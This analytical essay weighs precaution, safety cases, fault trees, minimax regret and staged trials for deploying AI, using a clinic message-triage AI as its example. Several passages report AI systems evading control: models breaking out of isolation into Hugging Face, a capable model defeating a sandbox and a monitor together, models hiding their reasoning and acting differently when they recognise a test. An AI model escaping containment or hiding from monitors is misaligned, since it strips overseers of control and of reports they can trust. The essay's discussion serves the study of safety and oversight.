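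Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year. The strong form would forbid keeping the old limit because of the risk from arsenic. It would also forbid the stricter limit, which carried its own unproven risk to health. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would lead people to give up their local water systems and dig private wells, where arsenic levels could be even higher. In the same way, the strong form would forbid the clinics to use the AI, which may miss emergencies, or to return to the old process, which led to 10 serious harms a year. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only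 because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong form creates a presumption that a company can overcome with evidence. American drug approval already works this way. A company must show that its drug is safe before selling it, so it has a reason to find out. Under the chemicals law of 1976, by contrast, the government had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, and basic toxicity data were missing for most chemicals in consumer products. Sachs adds that the test could also require a company to show that the benefits outweigh the harms.

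This largely answers the charge of paralysis, because the existing arrangement continues if nobody proves anything, but it does not show that the existing arrangement is safer. Sunstein also discusses drug approval as a case where long testing keeps useful medicines from patients. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. Even the largest trial the clinic network could run in a year might not reveal that the AI doubles the rate of serious harm. Assigning the burden of proof then comes close to making the decision, because the network may never be able to use the AI if it has to prove that the AI is safe, and the AI may stay in use indefinitely if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous.

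Some AI companies have accepted a milder version of this burden, in which they add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger but still release the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did this in 2025, after testing could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### Irreversible and catastrophic harm

Another way to save the principle is to apply it to fewer harms. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) defends special precautions in two situations. The first is when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can say how likely it is, so it makes sense to guard against the worst case. The second is when the possible losses are enormous, because people tend to underestimate how much such losses matter, even at low probabilities. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that officials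 have a further reason to delay, since the costs of a precaution may arrive immediately while the benefits lie in the distant future. But eliminating the worst case can cause more serious problems than it solves. For example, abandoning the clinics' AI to avoid a hidden fault could harm other patients through delays.

In the other situation, the harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood. Sunstein recommends accepting some burden now to keep the option of preventing the harm later. But Sunstein (2010) acknowledges in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time does not run backwards. A patient could die because the AI missed an emergency or while waiting for a reply under the old process, so the irreversibility of death cannot settle the choice between the two policies.

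The idea is more helpful when it concerns which choices remain available. A developer that keeps control of a model can withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. Delaying publication holds back outside researchers, who learn a lot from open models, but the developer can still publish next year. The clinic network faces a similar choice about its staff. If it keeps enough people who know the old process, it can go back when it learns of problems with the AI. The network would be paying these people for work that the AI could do, so it has to decide how many salaries the option is worth.

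## The view that safety can be argued from design

Precautions matter most when nobody knows how dangerous a system is. In some industries, engineers know a good deal about this before the system has any record. Passengers board a new type of aircraft before anyone knows its accident rate, and nuclear operators start a new reactor before anyone knows how often the design fails. Regulators allow this because the designers can explain why a serious failure is unlikely. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that confidence in an aircraft comes mostly from engineering decisions throughout its development, with test flights without a crash adding only a small part.

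Waiting for outcomes is often hopeless. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, gives the target for the electronics that keep an airliner flying as less than one failure in a billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to accumulate a billion hours. People who want to argue from design think AI developers should likewise explain in advance why a disaster is unlikely.

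### What goes into a safety case

The usual format for such an explanation is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. A good one also lists the remaining doubts. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, adds that an outsider should be able to check the case with much less effort than it took to write, and that the case should label any unsupported assumption as an assumption.

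The wording of the claim matters a lot. Jackson describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. To stop the pilot from using reverse thrust in the air, its software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning. The aircraft skidded over water on the runway without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust on the ground, and the plane ran off the end of the runway. The software met its specification, but the specification checked whether the wheels were turning when it should have checked whether the plane had landed.

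The clinic network could make a similar mistake by claiming that its AI forwards every message it classifies as urgent. A better claim is that the new process leads to no more than 10 serious harms a year, the number under the old one. The network might argue that the AI can cause serious harm mainly by leaving an emergency unread, and that this happens too rarely to exceed the limit. As evidence, it could offer the AI's results on messages labelled by physicians, and records of how soon doctors open the messages the AI forwards. But the labelled messages may be more clearly written than real ones, and patients who get quick replies may stop phoning when they feel worse.

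### Fault trees and shared causes

To put numbers on such an argument, engineers often draw a fault tree. They start from the event they want to prevent and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures would be enough to cause the event, their probabilities approximately add. If several must happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

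The clinics want to prevent an emergency message from going unread by a doctor until it is too late. This happens if the AI fails to forward the message or if the message gets lost afterward. Suppose a queue puts each forwarded message in front of a doctor, and an alarm alerts a nurse if nobody has opened it within an hour. Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 1,000,000 uses. The AI forwards 900 emergencies a year, so the network would lose one about every 1,100 years.

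Now suppose that the queue and the alarm run on the same server, and that a tenth of the queue's failures are server crashes that also silence the alarm. Both then fail about once in 10,000 uses, and the network loses an emergency about every 11 years. More generally, if each safeguard fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures come from a cause that defeats both, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

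With $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so the shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the joint failures. A better alarm on the same server would hardly reduce them, but moving the existing alarm to another server would reduce them a great deal.

The same tree also shows that the network should worry about the emergencies the AI misses. If the 800,000 messages left unread each year contain 100 emergencies, that is over a thousand times as many as get lost on the way to a doctor. The network could have a second AI read the messages as well. If each AI misses one emergency in ten and they miss them independently, only 10 of the 1,000 emergencies will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 100 will.

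### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers had the same hope for ordinary programs. Several teams would write the same program separately, a computer would run all the versions, and the system would use the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another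 program that had already been tested on several million.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so the shared mistakes had little to do with where the students had studied. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

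They cautioned that the result concerned one short program, with versions written mostly by people with little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. They added that separate versions could still be worth having, but that the benefit would be smaller than the independence calculation suggests.

Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. Versions written by the same model have an even more obvious source of shared mistakes than versions written by students at two universities. Similarly, if the clinics' second AI learned from text like the first's, it may well miss the same oddly worded messages, so the network should measure how often both miss the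 same message before claiming that the second AI adds safety.

### Where each kind of evidence runs out

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that no available evidence could justify the most demanding safety claims about complex software, though developers were already making them.

Reliability growth models provide one kind of evidence, using failures recorded during testing to predict how often a program will fail as programmers keep fixing it. Littlewood considers these predictions fairly accurate when the required reliability is modest. For very high reliability, the testing would take far too long, and small differences between the tests and real use start to matter. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Redundancy helps only up to a point because different versions of a program sometimes fail together, and estimating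 how often this happens seems to be as hard as measuring the reliability of the whole system directly.

That leaves good engineering practice, such as careful reviews and mathematical proofs about the code, which aims to remove faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice is therefore evidence that a program has no faults, and does not establish any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose good practice makes us 90% confident that a program has no faults. If it does have faults, we can't tell from good practice alone whether it might fail once in a billion uses or once in a hundred. If the rate is once in a hundred, the overall probability of failure on the next use is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000.

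This distinction is a particular problem for AI. A short program that runs an alarm might be perfect, but nobody thinks the clinics' AI is. Evidence of perfection is therefore no use, and the network needs to know how often the AI fails.

Combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but Littlewood and Strigini thought these would often still fall short by several orders of magnitude. Looking back in 2011, they wrote that much faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, so the main doubt could become whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers were correct. They also denied having set a universal limit on what anyone could show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

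They advised admitting when the evidence falls short. People can then keep the system out of use, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less demanding target. The designers of Britain's Sizewell B reactor relaxed one target without accepting a more dangerous reactor. They had wanted its computerised protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it was needed. After experts doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, an analysis of the whole reactor showed that once in 1,000 would be enough.

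I think the most useful lesson for AI is that a designer who cannot show that a component is very reliable can sometimes make safety depend on it less. Littlewood similarly suggests confining the functions that matter for safety to a part simple enough to get completely right. For example, the clinics could forward every message from anyone who left hospital in the past week, regardless of the AI's assessment. This rule would miss many emergencies, but for different reasons than the AI.

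### Safety cases at AI developers

The UK government's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024 and has since published templates for them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mention them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions leave out much of what makes safety cases useful elsewhere. The AI versions mostly begin once a model is finished, and argue that it is safe because the developer hasn't found anything wrong with it. One template puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

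OpenAI has since proposed starting earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because models behave in more complex ways with each new level of capability. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the case and estimating the risk independently. The training team would have to respond, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. This is a sensible way to keep the dissent from becoming a formality, although everyone involved would still work for OpenAI.

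OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and one before its release. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. In July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company learned not to rely on isolation alone. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape.

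In the fault tree, a server crash defeats two safeguards by accident, but a capable model might look for ways past both. The skill that gets it out of a sandbox could also help it avoid a monitor, and multiplying the layers' failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail. Having strong models attack the whole system is a better test than checking each layer separately, but it can miss weaknesses that the attacking models don't find.

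In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Littlewood and Strigini's argument supports this doubt. Following a long list of good practices can make a developer more careful without establishing how likely a disaster is.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

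Ordinary software does what its code specifies, even if the programmer misunderstood the problem. Engineers can read the code and sometimes prove things about it. The developers of a language model choose its training data and what to reward, but nobody writes the rule it uses to decide whether "my chest feels a bit tight" is an emergency. Developers therefore have much less to base a safety argument on when they argue from the model's design.

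Some researchers hoped to recover the missing design by studying the trained model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand its models fully by breaking them down into components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still study models' internals, but for now a safety case cannot rest on a full explanation of how a model works.

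Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Lindsey warns that this evidence may be getting weaker. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text may help, but Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A safety case that was convincing for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even if the developer keeps every safeguard. Test results are a weak substitute for an explanation, especially if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

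### Checking the arguments afterwards

Perhaps the most serious objection to safety cases is that people rarely check whether they turn out to be right. American authorities keep records of every fatal car accident, so researchers can find out which car designs are dangerous, but Jackson found almost no comparable data on software failures. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

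Regulators approve a new aircraft before they know its accident rate, but they know a lot about the accidents of earlier aircraft, and investigators have spent decades finding out which design arguments were wrong. AI developers have much less of this experience, and their systems change faster, which weakens the comparison with aircraft. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, but it would be better to find such weaknesses without an accident.

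The objection is a reason to write safety cases that people can check. Although serious harm is rare, many of the smaller claims in a case concern common events. The clinics' AI forwards 200,000 messages a year, emergencies or not, so a queue that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about 200 times. If the alarm is independent of the queue, it should almost never fail on the same messages. But if a tenth of the queue's failures also silence the alarm, about 20 messages will go unopened without an alert. The network can find these messages in its own records within a year, well before it could tell from serious harms whether the safety case was right.

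## The view that policies should limit regret under ignorance

The clinics can count how often their queue and alarm fail, but their records don't show how many emergencies are among the 800,000 messages that no doctor reads. A second year of the same records would only add another 800,000 unread messages. Analysts usually fill such a gap with an assumption and report a single number. On the fourth view, they should work out the range of values the evidence allows, and choose a policy that, for any value in that range, would not turn out much worse than the best policy for that value.

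### Incredible certitude

This view owes most to Charles Manski, who has long criticised policy analysts for "incredible certitude", exact predictions based on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) blames incentives, since scientists reward strong new findings and the public wants clear recommendations.

One result is "dueling certitudes", where analysts start from different assumptions and reach contradictory predictions. Suppose the company that sells the clinics' AI and a doctors' union both estimate how many emergencies it catches, though neither has looked at any of the unread messages. The company assumes that these messages contain no emergencies, so it reports that the AI catches every emergency. The union assumes that they are just as risky as the forwarded ones, so it reports that the AI catches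 one in five.

In *Acceptance speech*, Manski (2026) adds that false certainty hides the value of further research. If the network believes the company's figure, it has no reason to check the unread messages. Manski also encourages experiments where they are feasible, but calls them "far from a panacea".

Much of this work depends on separating two kinds of ignorance, sampling error and identification problems. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't solve an identification problem, because the records never contain the missing information. Manski addresses identification problems with partial identification, which uses data and believable assumptions to confine a quantity to a range.

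### What the clinics' records establish

Let $y = 1$ if a message is an emergency and $z = 1$ if a doctor reads it. The overall rate of emergencies is a weighted average of the rates among read and unread messages:

$$P(y=1) = P(y=1 \mid z=1)\,P(z=1) + P(y=1 \mid z=0)\,P(z=0).$$

Doctors read 20% of the messages, and 0.45% of those are emergencies. Write $q$ for the unknown rate among the other 80%. The overall rate is then

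$$0.0045 \times 0.2 + q \times 0.8 = 0.0009 + 0.8q.$$

Without any assumptions, $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the million messages contain between 900 and 800,900 emergencies. The width of this range depends only on the share of messages that nobody reads.

The calculation is useful even though nobody thinks every unread message is an emergency, because it shows how little the records establish by themselves and how much of any narrower answer comes from assumptions. Some real data are even less informative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the example of an American election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded, so without assumptions about the rest, the poll showed only that Trump's support was between 0.7% and 99.4%.

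The network can narrow the range considerably by making the modest assumption that unread messages are no riskier on average than forwarded ones. If so, $q$ is at most 0.45%, and the unread messages contain at most 3,600 emergencies. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further.

| Assumption about the unread messages | Emergencies among them | Share of all emergencies the AI catches |
|---|---|---|
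| None | 0 to 800,000 | 0.1% to 100% |
| No riskier on average than forwarded messages | 0 to 3,600 | 20% to 100% |
| At most a quarter as risky | 0 to 900 | 50% to 100% |
| The AI catches exactly 90% of emergencies, as it did in a test elsewhere | 100 | 90% |

Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. The second row is wrong only if the AI picks out emergencies less well than a coin would. The third row needs some reason for choosing a quarter, and the fourth needs the clinics' patients to write the way the patients in the test did. A network that reports all four rows lets readers stop at the last assumption they believe. (Having doctors read a random sample of the unread messages would narrow the range without any of them.)

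The most common assumption in practice is that data are "missing at random", meaning that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Dominitz and Manski report that published machine-learning research mostly relies on this assumption. For the clinics, it would give an estimate of 3,600, the ceiling in the second row. That estimate is far too pessimistic if the AI is at all good at recognizing dangerous messages, because it forwards the ones that look dangerous.

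Weak assumptions can be enough to rule out a number that people are using. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) made weak assumptions about people who had not been tested. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in New York on 6 April 2020 could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 64.5%, a range too wide to be very useful. But for Italy, the same approach showed that the disease had killed at most 8.6% of infected people, well below the 12.5% death rate among confirmed cases.

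The method also works for counterfactual outcomes. If half of the patients in some records received a treatment, nobody knows how the other half would have done on it, so the survival rate if everyone had received it has a range 50 percentage points wide. Combining groups can narrow such a range. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If all the patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, does not affect this result. If the three ranges had no value in common, the patients could not all have the same chance.

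### Choosing within a range

Suppose nurses at the clinics coach 9,000 patients with high blood pressure by message, and 70% have their blood pressure under control after a year. The network could have its AI coach them instead. The network concludes, from trials elsewhere and assumptions it trusts, that the AI's success rate would be between 60% and 90%.

Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, the nurses stay, because 70% is better than the AI's worst case of 60%. They would also stay if the AI's range were 69% to 99%, because only the worst case counts. Manski (2019) recalls in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and noted that it can lead people to disregard any amount of relevant evidence.

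A second rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. This requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the AI's possible success rates. If the network considers every rate between 60% and 90% equally likely, the average is 75% and the AI has the higher expected value. If it thinks new programmes usually disappoint, and its average is 68%, the nurses have the higher one. The evidence does not show which prior is right.

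Minimax regret, which Manski favours, chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the network assigns every patient to the AI and the AI's rate is 60%, it loses 10 percentage points compared with keeping the nurses. If it keeps the nurses and the AI's rate would have been 90%, it loses 20 points. So if all patients must get the same coaching, the rule selects the AI.

The network can do better by splitting the patients. Let $\delta$ be the share who go to the AI. If the AI turns out worse than the nurses, the regret comes from the patients who got the AI, and it is largest when the AI's rate is 0.60. If the AI turns out better, the regret comes from the patients who stayed with the nurses, and it is largest at 0.90. The maximum regret is therefore the larger of

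$$\delta\,(0.70 - 0.60) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\delta)\,(0.90 - 0.70).$$

The first rises with $\delta$ and the second falls, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal:

$$\delta = \frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.90 - 0.60} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

| Patients coached by the AI | Regret if the AI's rate is 0.60 | Regret if it is 0.90 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two thirds | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
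| All | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If the AI coaches 6,000 patients and the nurses coach 3,000, at most 600 people will have uncontrolled blood pressure because of the network's choice. The maximum would be 900 if the AI coached everyone and 1,800 if the nurses did.

Manski (2025) applies this formula to cancer drugs in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. Trials often compare a placebo with the highest dose patients can tolerate, and test nothing in between. If raising the dose never makes the drug less effective or its side effects less common, the trial results still put bounds on how good or bad a medium dose could be. When nobody can tell whether the medium dose is better, the minimax-regret policy gives it to some patients.

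Manski reports that splitting is controversial for people, though not for investments, because patients with the same condition get different care. Everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but that may not comfort those who get the worse one. Splitting also reduces the maximum regret in this way only if harm is proportional to the number of people exposed. Some decisions cannot be split at all, since a developer cannot, for example, publish a model's weights to only two thirds of the world.

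Regret is also a way to judge rules for choosing a policy from trial data. A rule's expected regret is the probability that it picks the wrong policy multiplied by how much worse that policy is. Suppose the clinics' message-screening AI would halve serious harm, from 10 cases a year to 5, and the network runs its year-long trial on a million messages. If it keeps the old process unless the AI does significantly better at the conventional 5% level, it will miss the improvement more than nine times in ten, for an expected regret of about 4.7 harms a year. If it adopts the AI whenever the AI's half of the messages has fewer harms, the expected regret is about 1.2. The looser rule adopts a dangerous AI more often, so the network also has to calculate the rule's regret in that case.

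These examples assume that the network knows the ends of its range exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them from samples. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes recent methods for finding minimax-regret rules when samples are small and some kinds of data are missing.

### Many simulated futures

When there are too many unknowns to describe with a single range, analysts can use robust decision making, which researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have developed since the early 1990s. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for one best-estimate future. Analysts run a computer model thousands or millions of times with different assumptions, and look for policies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives in nearly all of the runs. Some versions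 measure this by each policy's regret in each future, using the formula in *Lecture 04* (2025), from a university course.

With this method, analysts look for what the bad runs have in common, show this to the decision-makers, and often revise the policy. Unlike minimax regret, the method doesn't require analysts to choose a policy based on its worst run.

RAND has applied this kind of modelling to self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) considers letting the cars onto the roads once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, and compares 500 scenarios for how quickly they would spread and improve. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years,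 partly because cars on the road improve faster. The conclusion is less secure if early accidents would lead the public to reject the cars, or if nobody can tell whether a car is 10% safer.

Researchers have done less work of this kind on AI policy more generally. The LessWrong post *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for using these methods, and another, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, observes that existing AI scenarios are much more illustrative than comprehensive. A regulator could simulate a licensing rule under many assumptions about how fast models improve and how often tests miss a danger. But the regulator would have no data on future AI systems comparable to the long records of ordinary driving that traffic models can use.

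### Irrelevant options

The oldest objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose again that all 9,000 patients must get the same coaching, and that the AI's success rate is either 60% or 90%. The rule selects the AI, which has a maximum regret of 0.10, against 0.20 for the nurses. Now a company offers a rival program that would succeed with 85% of patients if the AI's rate is 60%, but with only 30% if the AI's rate is 90%. The best achievable result in the first case rises from the nurses' 70% to 85%, which increases the AI's maximum regret to 0.25, while the nurses' stays at 0.20. The rule now selects the nurses, even though the only change was the addition of a program that it ranks last, with a maximum regret of 0.60.

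The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious defect in 1954. Manski replies that the effect on people's welfare is what matters, and that the rule does not pick an option when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. The rule also passes a weaker test, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states formally. Roughly, adding an option that is not strictly the best in any possible case cannot change the choice among the others. The rival program is not such an option, because it is the best one if the AI's rate is 60%, so adding it does give the network information about what it stands to lose.

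This is a fair defence when the options are genuine, but companies may have reasons to invent some. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if an option is strictly the cheapest in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed decoy can make it win. This matters in practice because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. A regulator could reduce the danger by considering only options that someone has shown they can carry out. Anderson and Zachary also show that the problem has no neat mathematical solution, because under mild conditions any regret-based rule that is unaffected by irrelevant options amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

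### Extreme scenarios and priors

The other main weakness is that a single extreme scenario can settle the choice. Suppose someone suggests that the coaching AI might have a hidden fault that would reduce its success rate to 10%. If the network adds this to its range, the AI's share of patients falls from two thirds to

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.70}{0.90 - 0.10} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The fault has this effect however unlikely it is. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners choose $n$ continuous quantities, under fairly general conditions at most $n + 1$ scenarios determine the answer. The network is choosing one quantity, the AI's share, so at most two scenarios determine its answer. Planners who avoided probabilities because they seemed arbitrary may end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

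Minimax regret is still less vulnerable to this than minimising the worst cost. If one scenario is a disaster under every policy, minimising the worst cost selects whichever policy is slightly less bad in that scenario, even if it does much worse in all the others. Such a scenario has little effect on minimax regret, because the choice of policy makes little difference there. In Anderson and Zachary's simulations with random costs, two equally likely scenarios and three options, minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising the worst cost.

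Manski answers that the range should include only what is credible. But people who disagree about AI disagree about what is credible, so the argument moves to that question. Manski also acknowledges that decision theory doesn't help with possibilities nobody has thought of, so a small maximum regret is reassuring only if the list of possibilities is good.

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, think the network should estimate how likely the fault is. If it considers success rates from 60% to 90% equally likely when there is no fault, it should adopt the AI for everyone unless the probability of the fault exceeds about 8%. They add that nobody really avoids priors, since Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. To Bayesians, the two-thirds split looks odd because,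 if the network only wants as many successes as possible, splitting is optimal only when its average estimate of the AI's success rate is exactly 70%, and then every other split is just as good.

Manski replies that people often have no credible prior, that Bayesians disagree about which one to use by default, and that the choice affects the decision. This is a convincing argument against relying on an exact probability of a hidden fault, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all, because the network may have good grounds for thinking a fault is rare without being able to say how rare.

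Manski, and Anderson and Zachary, describe rules that use such partial knowledge by limiting the probabilities without fixing them. Suppose the network knows only the original range and is confident that the chance of the fault is at most 1%. It can then minimise the largest expected regret across all the probabilities those limits allow. The AI's share goes back up to two thirds, with a maximum expected regret of 0.07, slightly more than the 0.067 the network faced before it considered the fault.

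## The view that policies should be learned by small trials

On the fifth view, people who don't know how a policy will turn out should try it where a failure would do little damage, and extend it only if it works. Minimax regret is a way to choose once, with the evidence available at the time. But the clinic network answers messages every day, so if its policy does badly one month, it can try another the next.

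### From piecemeal reform to resilience

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for small trials in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Every reform has unintended effects. A reformer who changes one thing at a time can compare the results with what they expected and correct their mistakes, but someone who redesigns a whole society at once can't tell which change caused which result.

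The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to rules that forbid a new technology until its makers have shown that it is harmless, an approach he called "trial without error". People discover many dangers by encountering them, so a society that forbids small errors learns less and copes worse with surprises. Wildavsky accepted that preventing a danger in advance makes sense when people can predict it and know how to respond. Otherwise he preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it.

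Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that precaution doesn't work well because AI's risks are too hard to identify before people use it. They propose early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and expect these measures to help however AI develops. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, arguing that one weakness affects every product that relies on the same model and that a society that relies on secrecy is badly prepared for a leak.

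They also favour releasing models openly, which fits less well with trial and error. They admit that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But changing course would affect only models not yet released openly.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of society's transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change. The view depends heavily on this claim about speed, because trial and error works only if people can notice a mistake and respond before they take the next, larger step.

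### A staged release with stopping rules

In its original pilot of 20,000 messages, the network counted serious harms, which were too rare to reveal much. It could have learned far more from the same number of messages by counting missed emergencies. Suppose the AI drafts replies to 16,000 of the messages, and doctors read all of those messages before any reply goes out. The doctors will find about 2 missed emergencies if the AI misses them at a rate of 100 a year, and about 18 if the rate is 900 a year. They can step in before a patient comes to harm.

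The network decides in advance to pause if the doctors find seven missed emergencies. If emergencies arrive independently, this rule would wrongly stop the better AI about 0.5% of the time and fail to stop the worse one about 0.1% of the time. Because the count can only rise, checking it every day doesn't increase the chance of a false alarm. Setting the number beforehand matters because people who have spent a year building a system can usually find a reason not to count a miss against it.

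In the next stage, the AI answers a tenth of the network's patients by itself for a year. Doctors read a random tenth of the 80,000 messages it answers, soon after it replies. As in the regulator's sample of the same size, they would find about one missed emergency with the better AI and nine with the worse, so the network pauses the trial if they find five. If both stages go well, the AI takes over the rest of the messages, but doctors keep reading a sample and the network keeps enough staff to return to the old process.

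Expanding in stages limits the damage from some faults that no one could predict from the doctors' counts. A hidden fault that would harm a thousand patients in a day at full scale would harm about a hundred if it appeared in the second stage. The stages don't help if the fault first appears two years later or only under heavy traffic. A trial is also harder to keep small when the system can act outside it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

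### Why follow what has worked

Anyone who extends a policy because it did well in trials assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that justifying this assumption by past experience is circular, because the justification relies on the same assumption.

Hans Reichenbach offered a different kind of defence in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which philosophers call a vindication. He argued that induction will succeed if any method can, without claiming that it will succeed. If an event has happened $m$ times in $n$ cases, his rule is to estimate its long-run frequency as $m/n$ and to keep updating the estimate. If the frequency has a limit, then by definition these estimates eventually come as close to it as we like. If it has no limit, no method can find one. Reichenbach compared this to a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation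 will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

But many other rules pass the same test. After a pilot of 20,000 messages with no serious harm, Reichenbach's rule gives an estimate of zero. Another rule might add $100/n$ to the observed frequency, which gives 0.5%, or 5,000 serious harms in a million messages. The extra term approaches zero as $n$ grows, so both rules converge to the same limit, and the vindication gives the network no reason to prefer either estimate after the pilot.

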